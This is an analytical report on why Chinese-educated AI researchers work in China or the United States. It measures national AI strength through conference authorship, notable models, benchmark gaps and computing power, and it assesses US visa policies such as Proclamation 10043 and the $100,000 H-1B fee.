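The studies that count researchers record where people work but not why. The usual explanations are better research jobs in China, visas, suspicion of Chinese scientists in the United States, pay and family, but the evidence for them varies a lot.

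Research opportunities and visas are the best-supported explanations, because they can explain why more young researchers stay in China while established ones stay in America. The Carnegie Endowment names both as likely causes, saying that graduates can more easily find jobs in China's AI industry and that American visa rules have made it harder for them to leave. Sheehan and Zhuang add that five or ten years ago China offered few opportunities to work at the forefront of AI, but now researchers can do so without moving across the world and working in a second language.

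The timing helps a little to separate the two. The share of Chinese-educated authors working in China rose by 20 percentage points between 2019 and 2022, and by 12 over the next three years. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were founded in 2023, so the boom they represent came too late to explain the larger rise. That rise coincided with the pandemic, when both countries restricted travel, and with tighter American visa rules and long delays in visa renewals. But Chinese universities were also expanding their research then, which would have kept more students at home even with open borders.

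A better test would compare similar students who faced different rules. The American entry ban of 2020 covers only some Chinese graduate students. The share going abroad should have fallen much further among students covered by the ban than among the rest if visas are the main cause, and by similar amounts in both groups if jobs are.

Visas may also affect some people more than others. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), an article by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, quotes a researcher named Li, who expects elite scientists and founders to keep moving between countries because they have the money and contacts. Students and mid-career engineers may find this harder. This would fit a high stay rate among established researchers and a shrinking flow of new ones, but it is one expert's opinion.

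The survey evidence of suspicion concerns how people feel, not where they go. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey of university researchers who identify as Chinese, in which 42 percent reported feeling that the US government had racially profiled them. Some engineers also told interviewers that customs officers had confiscated and searched their devices or those of colleagues. If 42 of the 100 researchers from NeurIPS 2019 also felt profiled, at least 29 of them must have stayed, since only 13 of the 100 left. Suspicion may have driven some out and may deter students from coming, but most people who experience it evidently do not leave.

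Causes specific to China also cannot explain everything. The share of Indian AI researchers working in the United States has fallen as well, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and the AI Index figure covers all nationalities.

The evidence on pay is mostly anecdotal. The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026) reports that Damien Ma mentioned pay at companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI when he explained China's appeal, and Stan notes that Chinese AI and chip companies are giving their engineers shares to keep them. Neither compares this pay with what the same people could earn in America, where AI companies also pay very well. The shares may be meant to stop engineers from leaving for other Chinese companies rather than for jobs abroad.

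Family is the hardest reason to assess. Sheehan and Zhuang say only that people's reasons for returning vary and are often personal. A wish to be near ageing parents probably influences which researchers go home, but it is less likely to explain why the share in China has risen so fast, since researchers also had parents there in 2019.

Newspapers often illustrate the trend with lists of people who have returned. South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) includes a Nobel Prize winner and the creator of the first app for identifying plants. Such lists show that prominent scientists move to China, but not what share of scientists abroad do. Judging by MacroPolo's sample, NeurIPS 2019 had roughly 800 Chinese-educated authors at American institutions. If 10% of them moved to China over six years, that would be about 13 a year. A newspaper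 could therefore have filled a list of ten every year from that conference alone, even if nearly nine in ten of the 800 stayed in America.

The number of returnees can also rise without researchers abroad becoming more likely to return. In *The returnees*, Liu (2026) describes a "talent reversal" in which a growing number of AI researchers are going back to China. But there were three to four times as many Chinese-educated NeurIPS authors abroad in 2025 as in 2019. If the same proportion of them had gone home each year, the annual number of returnees would have more than tripled.

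## What a country's share of papers says about its strength in AI

Many people treat China's large share of AI papers as a sign that it will overtake the United States in AI, and then in economic and military power. They reason that a country with more papers has more talented researchers, that these researchers will build better AI systems, and that better systems will make the country more powerful.

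The Economist suggests that top researchers based in China could outnumber those in the United States by two to one in 2028 if the trend of the past decade continues. In the figures above, the ratio of NeurIPS authors in China to those in the United States rose from 0.67 in 2022 to 1.16 in 2025, and another rise at the same rate would bring it to 2.0 in 2028. But growth was slowing. The ratio rose 3.6-fold from 2019 to 2022 and 1.7-fold from 2022 to 2025. Brookings extends the argument from researchers to AI systems by ranking talent above chips and subsidies.

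### Researchers who don't publish

The organisations that write the most papers are mostly not the ones that build the leading models. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) counts "notable" models, which the research group Epoch AI selects for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or high citation rates. Companies built 93 of the 102 notable models from 2025 on their own, and universities built two. Yet companies write only about a quarter of American AI publications and less than a fifth of Chinese ones. Six mainland Chinese institutions were among the largest affiliations at NeurIPS 2025, but only Tsinghua is also among the 20 organisations that Stanford HAI lists as the main producers of notable models that year.

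Conference papers may therefore leave out many of the most important researchers, and more of them in the United States than in China. The Economist points out that leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories, while China's culture of open models may encourage researchers there to publish.

The evidence on disclosure partly supports this. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer reveal the size, training data or training time of several of their largest models. But Chinese companies also keep some information secret. Developers withheld the training code for 81 of the 102 notable models, so even if the other 21 were all Chinese, at least 14 of China's 35 notable models came without it. Chinese companies are more open mainly in that they release their finished models for download and publish technical reports on their methods. These reports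 are not conference papers, so this openness raises China's share of a conference's papers only if the same researchers also submit work there.

The undercount could matter without being huge. NeurIPS 2025 had 25,677 authors. China's lead over the United States was 5 percentage points, or about 1,300 people, by The Economist's count, and about 1,600 people by the Carnegie Endowment's. If American companies employ that many more unpublished researchers of the same standard than Chinese companies do, the two countries are level. That is plausible, but nobody can check it from author lists. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Huawei also have engineers who never publish.

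Growing secrecy could also explain some of the fall in the American share since 2019. Google lost its place as the largest institution at NeurIPS between 2022 and 2025, which might mean that its researchers are publishing less, or only that Chinese universities are publishing more.

### The teams behind GPT-5 and Meta's laboratory

Lists of the people who built a model avoid this problem, because they include staff who write no papers. The Economist found that 15 percent of the 483 people on GPT-5's contributor list, or about 72, had a degree from a Chinese institution. The list includes marketing, design and leadership staff as well as researchers.

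These other staff could explain why the share is so far below the 35 percent of US-based NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees only if they made up more than half of the list. Even if all 72 people with Chinese degrees were researchers, the share among researchers would reach 35 percent only if the list had no more than 207 researchers. Another likely reason for the gap is that the NeurIPS figure includes doctoral students at American universities, many of whom come from China.

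When Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta's Superintelligence Lab in June 2025, he named 11 researchers who were joining it. All 11 were immigrants educated in other countries, and seven were born in China, according to a memo described in Metz and Tan's New York Times report, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*.

Seven out of 11 is 64 percent, but the 11 were prominent recruits whom Zuckerberg chose to announce, so they can't show the makeup of Meta's AI staff. The two companies' figures also measure different things, since The Economist counted degrees for OpenAI while the memo gave birthplaces. Someone born in Chengdu who went to university in London would be included in Meta's figure but not in OpenAI's.

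Such lists show that people born or educated in China hold important jobs in American AI. They can't show whether the company could have found someone else, or how much each person contributed, since a designer and the inventor of a training method each count once. They are also weak evidence of China's own strength. The systems these researchers build belong to American companies, so the lists show one way the United States benefits from Chinese education.

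A team of a few hundred people can build a leading AI model. OpenAI credited 483 people with GPT-5, and DeepSeek's seven main papers had 356 authors. Based on The Economist's shares, NeurIPS 2025 had about 9,500 authors in China and 8,200 in the United States. Either country could staff many teams of this size, so China's lead of 1,300 authors is unlikely to decide which has the best model. The quality of the people on each team probably matters more, and a count of conference authors doesn't measure it.

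### Notable models

China produces far fewer notable models than the United States, though it should produce at least as many if papers led directly to strong systems. Two sets of figures for 2025 are in circulation because Stanford HAI revised its report using newer data from Epoch AI, which keeps adding past models to its database.

| Notable models of 2025 | First version of the report | Revised version |
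|---|---|---|
| Date of Epoch AI's data | 12 February 2026 | 22 April 2026 |
| United States | 50 | 59 |
| China | 30 | 35 |
| South Korea | 5 | 8 |
| US models for each Chinese model | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The revised figures are better, but either version supports the same comparison. The United States had 1.7 times as many notable models as China in 2025 but only 84% as many NeurIPS papers, counted by first author. That is about 31 papers per notable model in the United States and 61 in China.

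A model counts for every country where at least one author of its paper works, so international collaborations count more than once. Epoch AI also chooses the models by hand, and its staff may notice American releases more easily. The number of models is also a poor measure of how good the best ones are. The list included 20 models from OpenAI and 11 from Alibaba, some of them far from the best of their year.

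In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) argues that three American companies compete at the frontier, whereas dozens of Chinese companies make competitive models. The list partly supports this. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 41 models, about 70 percent of the American total, while Alibaba, China's largest producer, accounts for less than a third of China's. Having many capable companies makes China less dependent on any one of them, but it may also divide its researchers and chips among more projects.

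### The gap between the best models

In early December 2026, the best American model scored 65 on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, and the best Chinese model scored 47. The Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (祁瑞峰, 2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon on 62. No Chinese model was in the top ten, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was twelfth.

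The gap had looked much smaller a few months earlier, in March 2026, when Stanford HAI put the American lead at 2.7 percent. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the gap had fallen from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) scored that model at 57, comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

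Part of the change came from how the models were tested. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index that gives 60 percent of the weight to tests whose questions or answers are private. The top model's lead over the best open-weight model immediately grew from 3 points to 12, with Opus 5.5 on 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 46, although no model had improved or got worse. Since then the top score has risen by 7 points and Kimi's by 1, and this further widening does reflect new American models.

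Chinese models may do worse on private tests because their developers have trained them on the questions in public tests, or tuned them to do well on those tests. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a similar pattern when it compared that Chinese model with Opus 4.8. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7. But PortBench is also harder and covers a different skill, and a public test on which every model scores above 90 percent can hide real differences even if nobody has trained on its questions.

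Another way to express the gap is to ask how long ago an American company released a model as good as the best Chinese one. CAISI treats models like students taking an exam. In its statistical model, the probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*)),

where *θᵢ* is the model's ability and *δⱼ* is the task's difficulty. Fitting this to thousands of results would place all models on one scale even if they had not all taken the same tests. CAISI then rescales ability so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten.

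CAISI (2026) estimated the capability of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and that of GPT-5.5 at 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of tasks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, its model appeared to be only two months behind.

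| Chinese models | Source of the estimate | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek | 3–6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | 6 |
| GLM-5.2, cybersecurity only | CAISI | 4 |
| Average since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 |

DeepSeek's estimate comes from its technical paper, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations article *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. By Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed the frontier by 4 to 14 months since 2023, and every frontier model in that time has been American.

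China trails the United States in AI by several months, a small gap compared with the decades in which the United States dominated AI research. The gap has persisted while China overtook the United States in conference authors. Having more researchers may have helped China keep up with rapid advances in AI, but it hasn't yet given China the lead.

### Computing power

Researchers need chips to test their ideas and train models, and American companies have far more of them. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, 23 times China's $12.4 billion, although the Chinese figure leaves out much state funding. The difference in computing power could explain why China doesn't lead in AI despite having slightly more researchers.

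The evidence from individual models is less clear. Epoch AI estimates how many arithmetic operations developers used to train some of them, and scores each on its capabilities index.

| Model | Country | First released | Training operations | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
| Grok 3 | US | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139 |
| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
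| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

Skilled researchers can make up for a great deal of missing hardware. Elon Musk's xAI used almost 90 times as much computing power for Grok 3 as DeepSeek used for R1, and the two models scored the same. OpenAI used about an eighth as much for GPT-5 as xAI did for Grok 4, and got a better model. Epoch AI labels its figures for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max as speculative, but the estimates for Grok 3 and R1 are firmer.

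Computing power still matters. The table covers only training, but companies also need chips for failed experiments, producing training data and serving customers. A company that starts later also spends less because it can copy published methods and avoid known mistakes. It can also use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Qi argues that American companies are now trying to stop this, which would force Chinese developers to rely more on their own chips, data and methods.

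Chinese chips are improving. Gul reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on them, and that the model was soon among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. A low price can make a model popular, though, so this shows that Chinese chips can train a useful model, but not that they can train one of the best.

Computing power probably explains the remaining gap better, because the United States' lead in it is far larger than China's lead in researchers. But the two countries also differ in management, access to data and the experience of their best teams, and a comparison of two countries cannot separate these causes.

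### Does the best AI make a country powerful?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes the last step of the argument. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain lasting economic power from a general-purpose technology, one that many industries can use, by spreading it widely rather than by inventing it first. Germany led much of the new chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but in Ding's account the United States pulled ahead economically because it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who brought machine tools into one industry after another.

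In *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023), Ding argued that China was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, and that observers overrate China as a result. If Ding is right, NeurIPS authors are the wrong people to count when measuring a country's strength in AI. The engineers who adapt AI for hospitals, banks and factories matter more, and few of them write conference papers.

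China's many AI researchers could help to change that. The Economist notes that a large pool of people who understand AI makes new technologies spread faster, although China still has fewer AI researchers per head than the West. Gul also sees China as more concerned with practical uses than American companies, which put more effort into building artificial general intelligence.

Figures on adoption don't show which country is ahead. Stanford HAI ranks the United States only 24th in the share of people who use generative AI, at 28.3 percent, behind Singapore at 61 percent and the United Arab Emirates at 64 percent. This supports Ding's point that inventing a technology and using it widely are different achievements. But Ding's theory concerns productivity, which these figures don't measure, since a student who asks a chatbot for help counts as much as an engineer who automates a production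 line.

One reply to Ding is that AI can give a country power in some uses without spreading through its economy. A single government agency could use the best model to break into foreign computers. CAISI tested models on 41 security flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and scored how far they got in turning each flaw into a working attack. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent and GLM-5.2 21.4 percent. But GLM-5.2 matched an American model only four months older in overall cybersecurity ability, so a country would have to use such a lead quickly.

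A second reply is that AI may differ from earlier technologies because it can speed up its own development. Machine tools spread slowly enough for other countries to catch up. If the best AI helps its owners build the next version sooner, a lead of a few months could grow before anyone else adopts the technology. CFR suggests that this effect may already be widening the American lead, and Qi thinks it may matter more than chips, distillation or efficient engineering.

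### AI agents as researchers

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on their own. If they take over more AI research, the number of researchers a country has may matter less.

Agents can already do some of the programming that research involves. On PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, the software that Mythos Preview rewrote passed about 80 percent of the hidden checks. This score doesn't show how much of a researcher's job an agent could do, because an agent rewriting a program has a working original to copy, which a researcher testing a new idea lacks.

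If AI agents do a fraction *s* of researchers' work without taking up their time, each researcher can get through 1/(1 − *s*) times as much. China had 37 percent of NeurIPS authors in 2025 and the United States had 32 percent. If Chinese researchers had no agents, American researchers could make up that difference by having agents do only 14 percent of their work. At high levels of automation, small differences between agents matter more than large differences in the number of researchers. A researcher whose agents do 90 percent of the work gets through twice as much as one whose agents do 80 percent, which would offset even the two-to-one lead that The Economist thinks China could have by 2028.

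But Chinese researchers have agents too. Bloomberg Intelligence reported that GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding in June 2026, and anyone can download it. The advantage therefore depends on how much better the American agents are and how many each side can afford to run.

Running AI agents takes a lot of computing power. In Artificial Analysis's test of office work, Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task on average and cost more to run than Opus 4.8. A laboratory with few chips would struggle to give every researcher many such agents. As agents improve, the number of researchers a country has will probably matter less, and its supply of chips will matter more.

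Human researchers will still matter as long as AI agents fail at some essential part of research, such as choosing which questions to study or noticing that a result is wrong. Those who do these things well may become more valuable, because each can direct more work. Recruiting a few exceptional people would then matter more, and the number of authors a country sends to NeurIPS would be a worse measure of its strength.

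## Policies to attract and keep researchers

People who want the United States to compete for Chinese-educated AI researchers usually make four claims: that these researchers are a large part of the talent, that they would come or stay if the government let them, that their work benefits the United States more than China, and that the United States could not easily replace them. If any of the four is false, the argument is much weaker.

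### The case for competing

The claim about numbers is the best supported. Chinese-educated researchers make up 35 to 42 percent of NeurIPS authors in the United States. If those shares hold for the whole 2025 conference, that is about 2,900 people by The Economist's figures and 3,700 by the Carnegie Endowment's. The main objection is that conference authors are only part of the AI workforce, and the share is much lower on GPT-5's contributor list. But even that team would struggle without its 72 people with Chinese degrees.

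Most of those who came in the past stayed. The Scholars Strategy Network, an association of academics, cites an estimate from Georgetown University that more than 50,000 Chinese visa-holders with American STEM doctorates have stayed in America over the past 25 years. But they had all chosen to move there, and today's graduates may not want to. In CNA's *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), a Financial Times writer argues that more Chinese entrepreneurs now see greater opportunities at home than in Silicon Valley. If visas were easier to get, most of the people who come would probably stay, but fewer might come than before.

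Whether the host country gains more than China depends on how many researchers go home. Of the 100 researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed, 87 stayed in the United States and ten went to China. For China to gain more, each of the ten would have to contribute almost nine times as much as each of the 87. Newer graduates return more often. In 2025, 28 percent of Chinese-educated authors with foreign graduate degrees worked in China. At that rate, each returnee would have to contribute about 2.6 times as much as each researcher who stayed abroad. Both ratios are too low, because most returnees would have done research in China anyway, and only what they learned abroad is a gain. But averages miss the effect of a single founder like Yang Zhilin.

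The Hoover Institution study of DeepSeek provides some figures to support the objection. The 80 DeepSeek authors with any American affiliation average 4,108 citations, and most are now in China. The median for all the company's authors is 681. The two figures are not comparable, because a few highly cited people can raise an average a great deal. The study's career data also wrongly merges some people's records, which could have given some authors both an American affiliation and another person's citations.

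The claim that the host country cannot replace these researchers is the hardest to test. To replace them all, the United States would need at least twice as many American-educated NeurIPS authors as it has. Critics reply that there are so few Americans because foreigners take places and jobs that Americans would otherwise fill.

The US government argues in *Proclamation 10973* (Federal Register, 2025), which introduced a $100,000 fee for skilled-worker visas, that foreign workers are replacing Americans. According to the proclamation, the number of foreign STEM workers rose from 1.2 million in 2000 to almost 2.5 million in 2019, while total STEM employment grew by only 44.5 percent. But growth of 44.5 percent amounts to more than the 1.3 million added foreign workers if total STEM employment in 2000 was above about 2.9 million. It was far higher, so the number of American STEM workers also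 grew.

A 2017 study of computer scientists by John Bound, Gaurav Khanna and Nicolas Morales gives the proclamation better support. They estimated that without foreign workers, Americans' wages in the field would have been 2.6 to 5.1 percent higher in 2001, and their employment 6.1 to 10.8 percent higher. They also found that immigration had made Americans better off overall, which the proclamation leaves out.

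That study concerns ordinary computing jobs during the dot-com boom. Between 2019 and 2025, the number of NeurIPS authors working in the United States with American first degrees grew about 2.5-fold, and the number with Chinese first degrees grew about 2.9-fold, assuming that the number of authors grew in line with papers. Americans did not disappear from the field, but author lists don't record how many were turned down for a doctoral place that went to a foreign student.

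### Proclamation 10043

*Proclamation 10043* (Federal Register, 2020) is the American rule aimed most directly at Chinese researchers. President Trump signed it on 29 May 2020, and it took effect on 1 June. It bars Chinese citizens from entering the United States on a student (F) or exchange (J) visa to study or do research above undergraduate level if they have certain ties to an organisation that "implements or supports" China's military-civil fusion strategy. The proclamation defines that strategy as Chinese efforts to acquire foreign technologies and divert them to the military.

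A person has such a tie if the organisation currently funds them, or if they have ever worked, studied or done research there. Someone who studied for a first degree at a covered university at 18 is therefore still covered at 40. The text lists no universities, and the secretary of state identifies the people it covers "in his or her sole discretion."

Permanent residents, spouses of American citizens and members of the US armed forces are exempt. The government can also admit people whose field would not contribute to military-civil fusion, or whose entry is in the national interest. Because the ban covers only F and J visas, it does not stop someone denied one of them from working for an American company on a skilled-worker visa.

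The proclamation also directed the secretary of state to consider revoking the visas of people already in the country. The State Department had revoked about 1,000 by autumn 2020, and the Biden administration kept enforcing the ban, according to Law and Border, an immigration law firm. The AAU, which represents leading American research universities, and 40 other associations wrote to the department about reports that officials were applying the ban very broadly and delaying students' careers. The ban has no expiry date, and no president has ended it.

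### Student visas in 2025 and 2026

In late May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas and promised closer screening of future applicants. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank hawkish on China, noted that he mentioned "critical" fields without naming them. Days earlier, the State Department had paused all student visa interviews while it reviewed how to check applicants' social media.

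Two weeks later Trump reversed course. The Los Angeles Times' *Rubio vowed to revoke Chinese student visas* (2025) reports that he announced a pending trade agreement with China under which Chinese students could keep attending American universities. The Wire China's *London Deal Offers Little Solace for Chinese Students* (2025) notes that he gave no details. It adds that more than 277,000 Chinese nationals studied in the United States in 2023–24, about a quarter of all foreign students.

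Both statements announced policy without changing the law. A binding change came on 16 July 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ended the practice of letting foreign students stay for as long as their studies last, according to Law360's *DHS Finalizes Fixed Admission Terms For Foreign Students*. The News International's *Trump tightens visa rules for students, exchange visitors and foreign journalists* (2026) reports that most students and exchange visitors can now stay for up to four years and must apply for an extension if they need longer. Time reports that the first Trump administration had proposed a similar rule, which Joe Biden withdrew in 2021.

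The rule applies to students of every nationality. An American doctorate in machine learning usually takes five years or more, so most foreign doctoral students will have to ask for an extension in the middle of their research. *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules* (Chen, 2026) reports that the rule has worried both Chinese students in America and those planning to go. Its effect will depend on how quickly officials grant extensions and how often they refuse them.

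### The $100,000 H-1B fee

American companies hire most skilled foreign workers on H-1B visas, which last three to six years. There are 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees. Employers used to pay about $2,000 to $5,000 for each. Proclamation 10973, signed on 19 September 2025, added $100,000 to the cost for petitions filed from 21 September, unless DHS found that hiring the worker was in the national interest.

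The $100,000 H-1B fee covers fewer workers than it first appeared to. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *President Trump and USCIS announce $100,000 H-1B fee* summarises guidance from October 2025, under which employers pay only for new workers who are outside the United States or cannot change status from within it. Google would have to pay the fee to hire a researcher directly from Beijing, but normally not to hire a Chinese student who has just finished a doctorate at Stanford.

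Courts have disagreed about whether the fee is legal. In December 2025 a federal judge in Washington upheld it in a case brought by the US Chamber of Commerce, reasoning that presidents have broad power to restrict entry. On 8 June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin, in Massachusetts, ruled for 20 states and struck it down. He held that the fee was a tax Congress had never authorised and that the agencies had skipped the required public consultation.

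On 24 July, the appeals court in Boston refused the government's request to suspend the ruling against the $100,000 H-1B visa fee, Raymond (2026) reports in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*. Trump then extended the fee by a year, to 21 September 2027, while two appeals continued, according to Geo News' *Trump extends push for $100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026) and The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026). Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies* reports that a judge in California threw out the policies implementing the fee in October. The order remains in place, but the government can't collect the fee while the rulings against it stand.

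Meanwhile, DHS is trying to impose a fee through the ordinary rulemaking process. Bureaucracy Times' *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026) describes a proposed rule that would charge $103,265, with public comments due by 24 September 2026. Using this process would address the objection about consultation, but not necessarily the objection about taxation.

Other changes to the programme may help some AI researchers. The government holds a lottery for H-1B visas because demand exceeds supply, and DHS now weights it towards better-paid jobs. This should improve the chances of recruits to leading AI laboratories. But in January 2026 the governor of Texas ordered the state's public universities to get written permission from a state agency before sponsoring anyone for the visa.

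### How many AI researchers the rules reach

The government does not count how many AI researchers these rules affect, so the numbers below are rough estimates. They cover only Chinese-educated researchers.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | AI researchers it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Proclamation 10043 | In force | 300–600 students kept out, plus those who never applied |
| Threat to revoke student visas | Reversed by Trump in June 2025 | 1,000–2,000, if applied to everyone |
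| Four-year limit on student stays | Final rule issued in July 2026 | 1,000–2,000, many of whom would need extensions |
| $100,000 H-1B fee | Blocked by courts | 30–75 a year, if collected |

The estimate for Proclamation 10043 is based on FDD's figure of nearly 3,000 Chinese students whom the ban kept from studying physical sciences, engineering and computer science in America, and on the assumption that 10 to 20 percent of them would have worked on AI. If FDD's figure covers only the ban's early years, the total is now higher.

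Roughly 1,000 to 2,000 of the 2,900 to 3,700 Chinese-educated NeurIPS authors in the United States are students, assuming a student share of 30 to 50 percent. About 30 percent of researchers in the West are students, and the share is probably higher in this group because many Chinese researchers come for a doctorate. These 1,000 to 2,000 students are less than 1 percent of all Chinese students in the country, so revoking visas across the board would be a very blunt way to reach them. Many more students work on AI without publishing at NeurIPS.

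The H-1B estimate is the least certain. It assumes that newcomers each year equal a tenth of the Chinese-educated authors already in America, and that 10 to 20 percent of them come straight from abroad into a job. At $100,000 each, their fees would total $3 million to $7.5 million a year. Large AI companies could easily pay the fee, but a university or a start-up might not hire the person. Few employers of any kind have paid it, according to Raymond.

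### China's recruitment and travel limits

China has spent heavily to attract scientists from abroad. Its best-known scheme, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008 and became notorious in the United States, where prosecutors investigated some of its members. Reuters reported in August 2023 that China had quietly replaced it with a programme called Qiming ("enlightenment"), overseen by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Recruits could receive help buying a home and signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $700,000). Unlike the Thousand Talents Plan, Qiming does not publish its recruits' names, so outsiders cannot measure its results.

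Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang studied the older scheme's branch for young scientists in a 2023 paper in *Science*. They found that its recruits were very good but, as a group, fell short of the top tier of young scientists abroad. After moving to China, the recruits published more than similar researchers who had stayed abroad, mainly because they had more funding and larger teams. The study covers many sciences. Because most of the recruits were Chinese, it provides little evidence on whether China can attract foreigners.

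In October 2025, China introduced the K visa, which lets young foreigners in science and technology move there without a job offer or a sponsoring employer. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project notes that Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic member of Congress, called it a "powerful magnet" and contrasted it with American restrictions. Many Chinese social media users objected to the visa because young graduates in China were already struggling to find work. American critics of the H-1B make a similar objection.

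So far China has attracted few foreign AI researchers. The Straits Times reports that China still struggles to recruit them, despite offering lucrative research grants and the new K visa. In the Carnegie Endowment's 2025 sample, about 4,170 authors worked in China, but only around 130 of them (about 70 to 200, allowing for rounding in the published shares) had first degrees from another country. The United States had about 2,300 such authors. Some of the 130 in China must be Chinese citizens who went abroad at 18. These figures don't show the effect of the K visa, which began after NeurIPS had chosen its 2025 papers.

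The Chinese government also tries to keep researchers from leaving. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports. These limits seem to affect a small group of prominent people, so they can't explain why hundreds of thousands of graduates stay in China. But they weaken the claim that researchers would move to the United States if it let them in, since an American visa doesn't help someone who can't leave China. They may also deter researchers abroad who are considering returning but want to stay free to travel.

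### Singapore, South Korea, Hong Kong and Europe

Wang and Turner Lee (2025) warn in *Trump's immigration policies may threaten American AI leadership* that other countries are trying to attract the talent that the United States discourages. Singapore has probably had the most success for its size. It produces about five times as many NeurIPS papers per person as the United States, and a country of six million people would find that very hard to do without foreign researchers.

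South Korea has done well mainly by keeping its own graduates, and KAIST has risen twelve places in the Carnegie Endowment's ranking since 2022. Neither result shows that the country attracts many foreigners.

Hong Kong is well placed to recruit students affected by American policy. Fortune (2025) reported that the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology publicly invited Harvard students to continue their studies there after Trump said he would stop Harvard from enrolling foreigners. Two other Hong Kong universities promised to make applications easier. MacroPolo's tracker would show a student from Wuhan who chose Hong Kong over Harvard as having stayed in China.

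The Carnegie Endowment found that Europe was slightly more attractive as a workplace in 2025 than in 2022, but Europe still loses many of its own graduates. In May 2025 the European Commission announced 500 million euros over three years to attract researchers from elsewhere. Researchers submitted their NeurIPS 2025 papers that same month, so useful evidence on the scheme will have to come from later conferences.

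### Comparing the proposals

In November 2026, Damien Ma called in the Washington Post for the government to rescind Proclamation 10043. According to 凤凰网, he argued that America's rapid progress in AI depends heavily on top talent from China. The data support that premise more strongly than the idea that rescinding the ban would bring many researchers back.

By The Economist's figures, about 7,300 Chinese-educated NeurIPS authors would have been working in the United States in 2025, rather than 2,900, if the share working there had stayed at its 2019 level. The 300 to 600 AI students the ban kept out would account for only 7 to 13 percent of the difference, even if all of them had gone on to publish at NeurIPS. The ban's effect could be much larger if it also discouraged people from applying. But even if the ban ended, better jobs in China and other visa problems would remain.

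Rescinding the ban could still be worthwhile even if the gain is small, as long as the harm is smaller. The ban's supporters think the harm would be large. A 2020 White House fact sheet described the ban as a way to stop China from using graduate students to steal American technology, which it called a threat to the safety and economy of the United States. The proclamation says that China uses "some" students in this way, mostly postgraduates and postdoctoral researchers, but does not estimate how many. It also says that those with military ties are at high risk of being exploited.

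One student with access to the right laboratory could do serious damage, so the ban's supporters don't need to show that many students steal. They do need to weigh that risk against the loss of researchers. Historically, about nine in ten Chinese researchers who came to the United States for a doctorate stayed long term, so turning away 500 AI students could mean losing about 450 researchers. The loss may be smaller for this group, because people with military ties are probably more likely to go home. A student who is turned away may also do a doctorate at a Chinese defence university, which the ban's supporters don't want.

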